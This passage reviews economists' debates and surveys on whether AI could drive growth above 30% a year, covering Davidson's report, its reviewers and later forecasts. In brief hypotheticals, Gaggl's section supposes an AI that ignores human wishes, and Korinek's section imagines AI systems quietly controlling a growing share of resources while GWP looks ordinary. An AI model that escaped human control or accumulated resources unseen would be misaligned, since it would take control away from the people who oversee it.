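He did not dispute that growth had accelerated, and cited an argument by the economist Lant Pritchett that does not rely on ancient data. American income per person was 3,000 dollars in 1870. If it had always grown 2% a year, it would have been about 400 dollars in 1770, close to bare subsistence, and 57 dollars in 1670, too little to live on. So earlier growth must have been much slower.

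Ben Jones objected to treating a past tenfold rise in growth as a precedent for another, because the ratio depends on which ancient growth rate one picks. The rise to today's 3% a year was tenfold if growth started at 0.3%, 100-fold if it started at 0.03%, and infinite if it started at zero, but nobody would conclude that infinite growth is possible. In every case, growth rose by about three percentage points. He therefore thought history showed only that growth could rise by about another three points, to 6%.

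Davidson agreed that the ratio was sensitive and said he would rely on it less. He then imagined two economists in 1600, when growth had already risen from 0.03% to 0.3%. One argues that another tenfold rise is possible. The other replies that growth has risen by only about 0.3 percentage points, and that 3% growth would be crazy because the economy would double every 25 years. The first economist would have been right. Davidson also proposed using only growth rates that lasted for several doublings of output, which excludes rates close to zero.

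The example shows that adding percentage points can be as misleading as multiplying. But Davidson picked a date after which growth did rise tenfold. Someone who made the same argument in 1920, soon after growth first passed 3%, would not yet have seen such a rise. The precedent is still strong enough to support Davidson's claim, which is only that people shouldn't dismiss 30% growth out of hand.

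### A thousandfold rise in 25 years

Ben Jones wrote that at 30% annual growth, income would double every two and a half years and rise a thousandfold in 25 years. The increase would actually be about 706-fold. American income is now about 100 times what a person needs to survive, so he concluded that people would have to repeat all the progress in human history ten times over in those 25 years.

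Davidson pointed out that for most of history, better technology increased the population rather than income per person. The comparison is less extreme for total output, which has doubled about 15 times since 10,000 BCE and would double between nine and ten more times in 25 years of 30% growth. Davidson preferred to say that a decade of 30% growth would fit in as much progress as the last century. That is about right, since ten years at 30% multiply output 14-fold, which takes 89 years at 3%. Ben Jones accepted that he might have overstated the point.

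He then wrote that how long the growth lasts matters most. A century at 30% would multiply income about 250 billion times, which he considered practically the same as a singularity. But he conceded that if Davidson meant a limited period, "like a decade", then "things seem more plausible". This narrows the disagreement considerably, because Davidson's 30% probability is for growth in income per person that stays above 30% for just over ten years. Ben Jones still gave no probability, and finding the claim more plausible doesn't mean he found it likely.

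### Replacing machines, and people who object

Ben Jones also doubted that an economy could replace its equipment fast enough. The change from horses to aircraft replaced most stables with airports, supply chains and trained pilots. A technology a thousand times as productive would make most of these obsolete within a couple of decades. It might, for example, be cheap underground trains that cross the United States in a minute, which would require digging new tunnels.

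Davidson replied that large gains might not need new infrastructure. Some people already consume more than a million dollars' worth of goods and services a year, while the world average is about 10,000 dollars. Raising everybody to a million dollars would increase world income 100-fold, and if that took 18 years, growth would be about 30% a year. This reply is weaker than Davidson suggests, because although the economy would not need to invent anything new, eight billion people could not consume that much without an enormous number of new houses, vehicles and hotels.

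Ben Jones raised a different objection, that this would be catch-up growth. Growth models with AI describe the frontier, but most countries are far behind it, which economists usually blame on insecure property rights, corruption, political instability and civil conflict. He had not seen an argument that AI would solve those problems or reduce the lasting inequality within rich countries.

Davidson answered that countries also differ in skills, which AI could supply directly. He noted that highly skilled people who move to poor countries typically earn almost as much as they would in rich ones. Their pay suggests that skills matter a lot, but not that skills are enough, because many of them work for foreign organisations that bring their own money, equipment and rules.

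Ben Jones expected resistance from people whose skills or machines lost their value. Pilots and airlines would oppose whatever replaced aircraft, doctors and lawyers would try to keep AI out, and governments would be slow to dismiss employees in powerful unions. Davidson agreed that politics could delay growth significantly but doubted it could do so permanently, because if a single region allowed AI and robots to do all its work, the others would copy it or shrink in importance.

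If a region with 1% of world output grew 30% a year and everywhere else grew 3%, the region would produce half of the world's output after about 20 years. World growth would then be only 16.5%. One permissive region is therefore enough to prevent a permanent block on explosive growth, but if no other region followed, world growth would take decades to become explosive. The region would also need to import energy and materials from countries that might refuse to sell them.

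### Corn, cars and colliders

Ben Jones considered bottlenecks the central issue. In 2018, a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single machine. Corn has become so cheap that such harvests hardly affect GDP, and agriculture has shrunk from about half of American output to a couple of per cent. Spending has moved to things that improve slowly, such as repairing windows and treating broken legs.

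He added that even if machines could do every task, more machines might not produce more of what people want, a possibility the basic task model leaves out. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but a second car does not get a passenger home sooner, and too many cars would cause traffic jams. Real progress in transport means faster travel, which requires inventions. AI would therefore have to speed up research, which he thought would have its own bottleneck. An infinite number of theories can fit any set of facts, so scientists need new facts to choose between them. If an AI needed a bigger particle collider to test its ideas, the result would take many years.

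Davidson's replies address the bottleneck in services but not the time experiments take. He imagined AI experts in medicine, law, teaching and entertainment that could be copied as often as people wanted, and AI that guided plumbers and factory workers through unfamiliar jobs. He accepted that spending would eventually move elsewhere, but expected large gains first. Ben Jones saw no reason for such a delay, since prices fall as soon as supply rises.

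He is right about prices, but the gain does not depend on a delay. Cheaper services make people richer even while those services' share of spending shrinks. For making half of all tasks infinitely productive, one man estimates a 50% rise and the other a fourfold one. Their estimates depend mainly on σ, as explained above. At 30% growth a year, the first gain would be used up in about 18 months and the second in a little over five years. Neither is enough for a decade of explosive growth, so AI would have to move on to other tasks before the gain ran out. Davidson suggested that by then it might be designing robots or finding ways to extend life.

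### Would people want that much output?

The most pessimistic review came from Dietrich Vollrath, a growth economist at the University of Houston. Davidson asked him how likely explosive growth would be if AI could replace people in all tasks. Vollrath put the probability at about 0% for output and about 20% for productivity. Davidson's own estimate for output under similar conditions was 60%.

Vollrath distinguishes output from productivity because workers may respond to productivity gains by working less. Suppose productivity rises 30% a year and a third of that reaches wages. Wages then double about every seven years, so someone who starts work at 21 earns four times as much by 35, even without a promotion. They could retire, work 15 hours a week, or spend every second year travelling. People already work less than their grandparents did because wages have risen. If they cut back on work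 and investment as fast as productivity rose, output would not grow at all.

More leisure could offset explosive productivity growth for several years, but after that people would have hardly any work left to give up. To cancel out a 30% annual rise in productivity, they would have to use 23% less labour and capital each year. After ten years they would be using 7% of the original amount, and a 40-hour week would have shrunk to three hours.

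Davidson's more basic reply was that if AI and robots do the work, people can stop working without reducing the amount of labour in production. Vollrath accepted that this would probably be right eventually, but doubted it would happen within 50 to 100 years. He then shifted the argument from labour to capital, asking how many robot servants one family can use. Davidson suggested that this was again a question about what people want to buy, and Vollrath agreed.

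On demand, he observes that people want some of everything. As refrigerators became cheaper, most families bought one and spent the rest of their money on holidays, surgery or classes. Average productivity growth falls as spending moves towards products that improve slowly, which is Baumol's cost disease applied to what people buy.

For example, suppose productivity grows 50% a year in one half of the economy and 10% in the other, σ between their products is 0.5, and workers can move freely. Average growth starts at about 30% and falls to about 17% after ten years and 12% after twenty, approaching the 10% of the slower half. Demand slows growth in this example, but productivity still rises sevenfold in the first decade, and the final growth rate is more than three times today's. If the slower half did not improve at all, growth would fade to zero and productivity would never rise more than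 fourfold.

Growth therefore depends on how fast the slowest-improving products improve. Vollrath doubted that AI could do much for these products. He asked how it could innovate on a massage, an exercise class or a restaurant meal, and said he did not want to eat any faster. He expected people to seek out traditional, handmade goods because they take so much work. He said he would be wrong if AI improved every product quickly, if products turned out to be substitutes, or if AI kept inventing new things to buy.

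This kind of argument does not by itself establish a limit on growth. Farmers in 1700 could have used it to argue that growth would never reach 3%, since food took up most of their spending and farming improved slowly. Growth rose anyway, because farming improved enough and many new products appeared. Ruling out 30% growth requires showing that some large part of spending cannot improve fast enough. Vollrath's examples are plausible candidates, but he did not estimate how large that part would be.

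### What Vollrath conceded

Vollrath thought AI in research was Davidson's best argument. If the stock of AI grew 20% a year and the number of human researchers 2%, using AI in research should raise productivity growth about tenfold, even though ideas get harder to find. He also suggested another route, based on work by Robert Solow and Olivier de La Grandville, in which AI makes capital a good enough substitute for labour that investment alone can keep income per person rising.

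In their later emails, Davidson pointed out that average world income was only about a sixth of the American average, so catching up would raise world output about sixfold without anybody running out of things to buy. Vollrath called this a good counterargument, although at 30% growth output would rise sixfold in about seven years, and his own argument would then apply.

He was less impressed by Davidson's appeal to the very rich. Jeff Bezos had perhaps 60,000 times Vollrath's wealth but not 60,000 times as many refrigerators. Most of Bezos's income goes into further investment, and some of the rest probably buys things made in deliberately unproductive ways, such as a suit of hand-spun Peruvian yarn. Vollrath imagined 99 ordinary people who each consume one unit of goods, made with one unit of inputs, and one Bezos who consumes 10,000 units, each made with two units of inputs. If everybody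 consumed like Bezos, productivity would fall slightly, from just over half a unit of goods per unit of inputs to exactly half.

But in the same example, total consumption rises 99-fold, which would require about 100 times as many inputs. A human workforce could not supply them, but an expanding AI workforce might. The example therefore supports Vollrath's doubts about productivity much better than his 0% for output, at least for goods that buyers would accept from a machine.

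Vollrath also conceded that some wants may have no limit. People would probably pay for even tiny improvements in their health, and would care more about living longer as life got better. "I always want more health", he wrote, but not always more butlers. Countries competing for power might likewise spend more on weapons as weapons became cheaper. He was sure that productivity would stop rising at some point, but was open to that point being 100 or 1,000 times today's level. At 30% growth a year, productivity would reach those levels in about 18 and 26 years, so his openness to them is difficult to reconcile with near-certainty that explosive growth will not happen. He expected the rise to take decades or centuries and did not revise his figures.

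He also complained about the burden of proof. His daughter tripled in weight in her first year, and at that rate she would have weighed 2.7 billion pounds at 18. A theory of how children develop predicts her later weight better than her early growth does, and he thought economic theory should likewise count for more than a curve fitted to 10,000 years of data. Davidson replied that he had meant to present steady and accelerating growth as two competing starting points, and he edited the abstract to clarify this.

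### How long until everyone is a billionaire?

Paul Gaggl, an economist at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, spent about seven hours on his review and was much more sympathetic. He compared research to fishing in a large pond that holds a finite number of ideas. People catch fewer as the pond empties, but he thought a sufficiently intelligent AI might keep catching them at a high rate. He could not tell whether this would bring growth above 30%, but saw no reason to rule it out.

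He then asked how long such growth could last before people had everything they could use. As an upper limit on consumption, he used 4 billion dollars, roughly the amount by which Bill Gates's wealth grew between 2017 and 2018. Average world output was about 23,000 dollars per person, adjusted for price differences between countries. At 2% growth, the average would take more than 600 years to reach 4 billion dollars. At 30%, it would take 46 years, and doubling the population as well would add less than three. Gaggl concluded that a few decades of explosive growth were conceivable but that output growing to infinity was not very plausible.

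A rise in wealth is a poor measure of consumption, since Gates did not spend most of the money. But because growth compounds, the time needed to reach the limit depends only moderately on how high the limit is. If people had enough at 100 million dollars a year, reaching that level would take about 32 years, and if they had enough at one million, it would take 14. Even the one-million limit allows the decade of growth that Davidson's definition requires, as long as supply can keep up.

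Davidson suggested that people might want better technology even after that. Gaggl agreed that innovation could continue, but said that if people wanted more variety instead of more goods, GWP per person might stop growing while their happiness kept increasing. He also asked whether people would stay in charge, a question outside the growth models. An AI that ignored human wishes might have no interest in raising output.

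### What GWP would leave out

Korinek's main objection was to forecasting GWP, which statisticians designed around human needs. A server farm counts as investment, but most of what an AI system uses, such as electricity and maintenance, counts as an intermediate good, which GWP leaves out. If AI systems also drove up the price of energy, people could afford less and their measured income might fall.

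Korinek described two trading islands, one inhabited by people and the other by AIs. The people sell oil, and the AIs sell them wonderful services. The AIs' technology doubles every year, but their services are only a small part of what people buy, so human GDP rises modestly while AI GDP almost doubles every year. If AI services made up 2% of human spending and people received twice as many every year, this would add about two percentage points to human growth, minus whatever people lost because oil became more expensive. Korinek considered an AI takeoff with a relatively stagnant human economy one of the most important scenarios.

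The objection has limits, because the national accounts count new server farms as investment. An AI economy that kept building them where statisticians could record them would raise GWP even if people consumed very little of what the machines produced. GWP would leave out more of the growth if AI systems used up most of their output in running costs, or if they traded mainly with one another and the trade went unrecorded.

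Vollrath and Korinek both separate technological progress from GWP, but for different reasons. In Vollrath's account people choose not to produce more, while in Korinek's there is a lot of production that people neither consume nor count. The difference matters when using growth to judge AI's dangers, because in Korinek's scenario GWP could look ordinary while AI systems controlled a growing share of the world's resources. Davidson adopted part of the idea in his exchange with Ben Jones, where he wrote that human GDP and AI GDP should be separated, and that AI GDP could plausibly grow 30% a year for longer.

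### Whether growth laws will hold

Korinek's second concern was that economists do not fully understand why growth models work. The models summarise the combined results of millions of decisions, and nobody knows how long the patterns will last. He compared these patterns to the growth in the size of living things. Organisms remained single cells for billions of years, then grew larger at an accelerating pace until the dinosaurs. Extending that curve would predict animals tall enough to touch the moon.

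He thought several unrelated processes might have produced steady growth by coincidence, and that the same could be true of the acceleration before it. He would put some weight on steady growth continuing, some on acceleration, and significant weight on neither pattern holding. Davidson agreed. He added to the report that all growth models might omit something important, and he allowed for this in his probabilities.

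Garfinkel made a similar criticism of Roodman's curve in the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* After reading historians, he found the past so varied that he would be very surprised if one variable, some random noise and a few fixed parameters could describe it. Roodman answered with research by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which showed that people can forecast better if they also take a view that ignores the details of a case. This is a fair defence of using simple models alongside detailed history, but it is weaker for Roodman's purpose, because he admitted the benefit might hold only for the near future.

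Korinek did not think growth models could predict when transformative AI would arrive. Such a prediction would require data from the past two centuries to show technology slowly becoming a better substitute for labour, and he saw no clear sign of that trend. He recommended using the models to identify what to watch for, namely increasing returns to inputs that people can accumulate. He also wanted more attention to practical limits such as energy. With those reservations, he agreed that people should take seriously the prospect of accelerating growth over timescales that matter to them.

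### Reviews of the models behind the reports

The chapter by Aghion and colleagues supplied much of the theory for the bottleneck argument. The Unjournal, which publishes signed evaluations of research, commissioned two reviews of the chapter. Seth Benzell gave it 80 out of 100. Trammell gave it 92 and called it the best economics paper yet published on AI-driven growth.

Trammell also thought the chapter played down its most dramatic result. One of its examples implies that if machines do all production and research, output always becomes infinite at a finite date, however quickly ideas get harder to find. He wrote that this could have been the headline, yet the chapter never quite states it. The result is this strong because the model has no land or other fixed input, which makes any positive *r* greater than *f*.

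He found a mistake in the proof for this example, and the authors corrected it. By the time he finished, the chapter had ten corrections, none of which changed its main conclusions. He also praised the chapter's model of ordinary automation, in which growth is steady and income shares are stable, as a powerful argument that AI will continue this pattern for the foreseeable future.

Benzell mainly criticized the model for holding the saving rate constant. In his own work, young people save out of their wages and old people spend their savings. As automation moves income from wages to capital, the young have less to save, so investment falls, sometimes so far that a more productive technology leaves later generations poorer. The criticism also affects Davidson's argument, because the acceleration in his models comes from investing a steady share of output in more machines.

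How much Benzell's mechanism matters depends on who saves. If only workers saved, and labour's share of income fell from 60% to 0.6%, investment as a share of output would fall 100-fold and the acceleration would stop. But rich owners of capital also save, as Vollrath observed about Bezos, and companies reinvest their profits. The mechanism is therefore more likely to slow growth than to prevent it, unless governments tax the gains heavily and spend them on consumption.

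Aghion and his co-authors wrote that the evaluators "make many excellent points, and we agree with them all." Two years earlier, one of the co-authors, Ben Jones, had called 30% growth very unlikely. These views are consistent because the explosive result applies once machines do everything, and he doubted that they would.

### Later growth models

The economist Ben Golub reviewed *GATE*, Epoch AI's simulation of AI automation, and recommended publishing it after revisions. He especially liked its distinction between better software, which improves every chip already in use, and better hardware, which improves only new chips. He disagreed with the idea that an economy accumulates "digital workers". Companies switch copies of an AI on and off as needed, so they accumulate algorithms and chips instead. The disagreement is mainly about wording, since more chips still allow more copies to run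 at once.

Golub's more serious criticism was that *GATE* keeps the elasticity between human and AI tasks fixed. An AI that at first makes experienced staff more valuable by doing routine work might later supervise or replace them. If the elasticity changed during the transition, or differed a lot between industries, he thought many of the model's qualitative predictions might not hold. He also questioned the usual assumption that companies do too little research because others share the benefits. Companies also ignore some of the risks AI poses to others, he argued, so society might gain from slower development.

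Epoch AI's *AI and Explosive Growth Redux* concludes from *GATE* that Baumol effects are overrated, because explosive growth appeared in the model faster and more robustly than its makers had expected. This result answers some of the worry about slow tasks in production. It does not answer Vollrath's objection, because *GATE* has many tasks but in effect only one consumer good, so spending cannot move from products that improve quickly to products that improve slowly. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), an article from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, treats both Davidson's report and Erdil and Besiroglu's review as useful thought experiments with limited methods.

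| Point | Reviewers' positions | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth since 1900 does not rule out faster growth | Vollrath, Korinek and Gaggl agree with Davidson | Accepted |
| AI researchers could remove the limit that population sets on new ideas | Vollrath and Gaggl agree; Ben Jones agrees in theory | Accepted in theory |
| If machines did all production and research, growth would explode in standard models | Trammell draws this from the chapter by Aghion and colleagues | Accepted in theory |
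| 30% growth could last for about a decade | Gaggl finds it conceivable, Ben Jones "more plausible" than a longer period, Vollrath about 0% likely | Disputed |
| A past tenfold rise in growth is a precedent for another | Ben Jones rejects this; Davidson relies on it less than before | Disputed |
| Slow-improving goods and services will hold growth below 30% | Ben Jones and Vollrath expect this; Davidson expects large gains first | Disputed |
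| People will take the gains as leisure | Vollrath expects this; Davidson replies that machines can do the work | Disputed |
| Political resistance will prevent explosive growth | Ben Jones expects it to slow growth meaningfully; Davidson expects only a delay | Disputed |
| Experiments will be too slow for research to speed up that much | Ben Jones raises this; Davidson's replies do not address it | Unresolved |
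| GWP would record the growth of an AI economy | Korinek doubts it; Davidson suggests measuring AI GDP separately | Unresolved |
| Today's growth models will still apply once AI replaces people | Korinek is doubtful, and Davidson accepts the uncertainty | Unresolved |
| People will keep investing enough as wages lose their share of income | Benzell questions this; Aghion and his co-authors accept the criticism | Unresolved |

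## Surveys, forecasts and debates among economists

The reviewers of Davidson's report had agreed to consider explosive growth. Most economists who forecast long-run growth have answered more ordinary questions, which did not mention AI until recently.

### A survey for climate models

Christensen and co-authors surveyed experts on growth to give climate modellers a range of growth rates for projecting future emissions, and published the results in 2018. A panel of peers nominated economists who had contributed to research on growth, and the survey went to those with the most nominations. Each expert estimated the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles for average yearly growth in world income per person to 2100. The combined answers fit a bell curve with a mean of 2.06% and a standard deviation of 1.12 percentage points. According to Davidson, no expert's 90th percentile was above 6%.

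On that curve, 30% growth is 25 standard deviations above the mean, but this overstates the survey's evidence against explosive growth because the experts were forecasting an average over about ninety years. If growth were 30% for one decade and 2% for the other eight, the average would be about 5%. An expert could therefore have expected an explosive decade and still given a 90th percentile below 6%. However, the combined curve puts the chance of an average above 5% at less than 1%, so the group as a whole must have thought even one such decade very unlikely.

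The experts also disagreed more than the combined figures show. The Modeling Uncertainty Project's *Expert Survey on Long-Run Economic Growth* (2015), a set of slides on the first 11 responses, gives a separate curve for each expert. The lowest is centred on growth of 0.6% a year and the highest on 4.3%. The highest curve puts the chance of average growth above 5% at roughly one in four, though that expert may have been thinking of poor countries catching up.

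Davidson gives several reasons to treat the survey with caution. It did not ask about AI or about outcomes the experts thought less than 10% likely. It showed them growth rates only for 1900–2000, so they saw no sign of acceleration. They rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10, where 5 meant someone who had studied the subject without specialising in it. He still considers the survey more compelling evidence against explosive growth than any other conventional forecast, because experts, unlike most forecasting models, can allow for a break with the past.

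### Forecasts for three kinds of AI progress

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked about AI directly in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, using a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran between October 2025 and February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy organisations), 38 "superforecasters" with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and 401 members of the public. Participants took about eight hours on average. Only about 3% of the invited economists and AI experts finished. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers reweighted their answers to correct for these differences.

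Participants forecast American GDP growth, first given everything they expected and then under three scenarios for AI in 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all five-day programming jobs, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, shortens years of research to months or days, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory.

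The scenarios described what AI could do as cheaply and reliably as people. According to the instructions, regulation or practical difficulties might delay its use. The table gives the median forecasts, with the range between the median 10th and 90th percentiles in the last column.

| Group | 2025–29, all things considered | 2025–29, rapid | 2045–49, all things considered | 2045–49, rapid | Range for 2045–49, rapid |
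|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average and the moderate one 47%. They expected substantial progress in AI but economic growth close to its recent rate. Even under the rapid scenario, they forecast growth below the 4.1% a year that the United States averaged from 1951 to 1973. Some AI experts forecast growth well above 10%, but the median forecast among AI experts was still far from explosive.

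In their written explanations, economists most often said that new technologies spread slowly, citing electrification, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Under the rapid scenario, they forecast an economy that still depends on human workers, with 55% of American adults working or looking for work in 2050, down from 62% today, and labour's share of output at 45%, down from 55%.

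Like the earlier survey, this one displayed past growth rates prominently, and Karger and colleagues concede that participants may have kept their forecasts too close to those rates. The scenarios also stop in 2030, so forecasts for the late 2040s depend on what each participant imagined AI would do after that.

### Two reasons to expect modest growth

Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) gives one of the lowest forecasts. Its main result, as reported by Karger and colleagues, is that AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP) growth by about 0.07 percentage points a year. In such calculations, the gain is roughly the share of the economy that AI affects multiplied by the percentage cost savings there. For example, if AI made tasks worth 5% of output 14% cheaper over ten years, TFP would rise by 0.7%, or 0.07% a year.

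The result is small because Acemoglu assumed that AI would take over a limited set of tasks in the near term. He judged that most of the tasks exposed to AI were of low value, too hard to automate reliably, or both. Other economists got much larger numbers from similar calculations with different assumptions. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated 0.5 to 1.3 points a year, starting from the tasks that GPT-4 could do with supporting software. They added that the gains would probably be temporary unless AI also automated the production of ideas.

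These estimates don't contradict the models of explosive growth, in which AI does nearly everything. Aghion also helped develop one of those models. Acemoglu's figure is a forecast for a particular level of AI capability, so it becomes less relevant as AI becomes able to do more tasks.

Charles Jones also expects modest effects at first, but for a different reason. In his 2026 essay, he accepts that growth could accelerate if machines could do every task, but expects weak links to delay the large gains. In slides from February 2026, he sets out two scenarios. In the first, billions of virtual research assistants invent better chips, robots and medicines, and growth rises substantially over the next 25 years. In the second, AI merely keeps growth at 2%. He sums up his simulations with Tonetti as "Growth could indeed explode — but slowly!" He expects AI to change the world much more between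 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He thinks a transformation that takes 30 years instead of five could end up just as large, and that people should use the extra time to prepare.

If AI learned to do another tenth of the economy's tasks cheaply, Acemoglu's method would give a much higher forecast. Jones's forecast would change less, because the remaining weak links would still limit growth.

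### Clancy and Besiroglu

In spring 2023, the economist Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI discussed what would happen if AI could do most or all human tasks. *The Great Inflection?*, published by the magazine Asterisk that June, defines explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's rate for at least ten years. In practice this means about 20% a year, below Davidson's threshold of 30%. Given such AI, Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65% and thought anything from 25% to 75% was reasonable. Clancy, then a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, put it at 10–20%, with most of that probability on growth near the low end of the explosive range.

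They both thought AI would probably raise growth and accepted that growth had accelerated on this scale before. Clancy also accepted that, in the models, AI differs from earlier inventions because it can produce ideas. They agreed that explosive growth would probably require AI to automate either everything, or a large part of the economy very quickly.

Clancy's main evidence was that growth stayed at about 2% over the last century, even as machines took over unloading ships, assembling products and doing calculations, which freed people for other work. Besiroglu replied that each of those machines replaced only a small part of production, and firms had to make many expensive changes to use it. AI that could do anything a person can might take over many tasks at once. Investors can also buy more computing power much faster than they can find more engineers.

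Besiroglu estimated that output could rise 10- to 100-fold even if people still had to do a quarter of all tasks. In the task model described earlier, if all the freed workers move to the remaining tasks, output rises 16-fold when σ is 0.5 and about sevenfold when σ is 0.3. A sevenfold rise over ten years is about 22% a year, which is explosive by their definition, but over 30 years it is only about 7% a year. Whether growth is explosive therefore depends more here on the speed of adoption than on whether AI can do the last quarter of tasks.

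Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow the adoption of AI. Many jobs leave no written record to train on, so an AI might have to learn them as slowly as an apprentice does. People may insist on human performers, teachers and judges. Some work, such as competing advertising campaigns, mostly cancels out. Besiroglu answered that the tasks holding back growth would become the most profitable to automate, so investors would concentrate on them. Clancy pointed out that this incentive had existed throughout the twentieth century without speeding up growth.

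Ben Jones objected that experiments take time. Besiroglu replied that engineers could launch dozens of rocket designs at once, instead of launching one, studying the failure and building another. He added that AI could design more informative experiments and replace some of them with simulations. Clancy called this speculative. If researchers now spend half of a project waiting for results, AI that did all the thinking instantly would only double their speed. To make research ten times as fast, the experiments would also have to take a fifth as long. Running them in parallel could achieve that for rockets, but it helps less when a drug trial has to wait for a disease to progress.

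**Regulation.** Clancy expected democracies to be slow to update rules such as those on licences, planning permission and clinical trials. Besiroglu replied that the cost of training AI was falling by about 60% a year, so enforcing restrictions would soon require surveillance on a possibly unprecedented scale. He added that the potential gains would give people strong reasons to remove or evade the rules, and that those who profited from AI might gain political power. Clancy objected that these arguments assume AI has already become extremely powerful, which the other bottlenecks might prevent. Besiroglu conceded that it was hard to be confident either way.

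Clancy expected many small obstacles to combine to prevent explosive growth, though he did not think any single one would be enough. This is plausible, but neither he nor Besiroglu estimated how much of the economy each obstacle would affect or for how long. Their probabilities therefore depend largely on how much each trusts growth models in conditions they were not built for. Clancy trusted the models' prediction that growth would rise, but not their estimates of how much.

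### Disagreement about AI and about growth

Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve and much less about its economic effects. Karger and colleagues tested this claim by dividing up the variation in the economists' forecasts.

Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about the effects of AI rather than how fast it will progress. About 84% of the variation in forecasts of American growth in 2025–29 came from each economist's own uncertainty. Another 16% came from economists making different forecasts for the same AI scenario, and only 0.3% from disagreement about how likely the scenarios were. For 2045–49, these two kinds of disagreement accounted for 19% and 0.3% of the variation, respectively.

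The 0.3% is small partly because these economists expect AI progress to have little effect on growth. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a chance of about 7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. If rapid progress adds 0.8 points to growth, increasing its probability from 7% to 20% raises expected growth by only 0.1 points. If it added 27 points, the same change would raise expected growth by 3.5 points. Disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive therefore has a large effect on growth forecasts if that AI is expected to cause explosive growth.

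Participants may also have disagreed about AI even when they were given the same scenario. Those who departed from the rapid scenario's description usually assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. Karger and colleagues interpret this as evidence that participants understood the scenario similarly, but slower progress in robotics would make physical work a bottleneck. In the task model with σ at 0.3, unlimited cognitive work raises output by 19% if nobody changes jobs. Spread over 20 years, that adds about 0.9 percentage points a year to growth, close to the one point that economists added to growth in the late 2040s under the rapid scenario. The match may be a coincidence, but it shows that a modest forecast can come from doubts about robots as well as from doubts about growth theory.

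Neither survey covered the case where machines could do every job. The only estimates of the chance of explosive growth in that case come from individuals and use slightly different definitions. Vollrath put the chance at about 0%, Clancy at 10–20%, Davidson at about 60% and Besiroglu at 65%. All four assumed AI that could do most or all human work, so they disagree mostly about economics.
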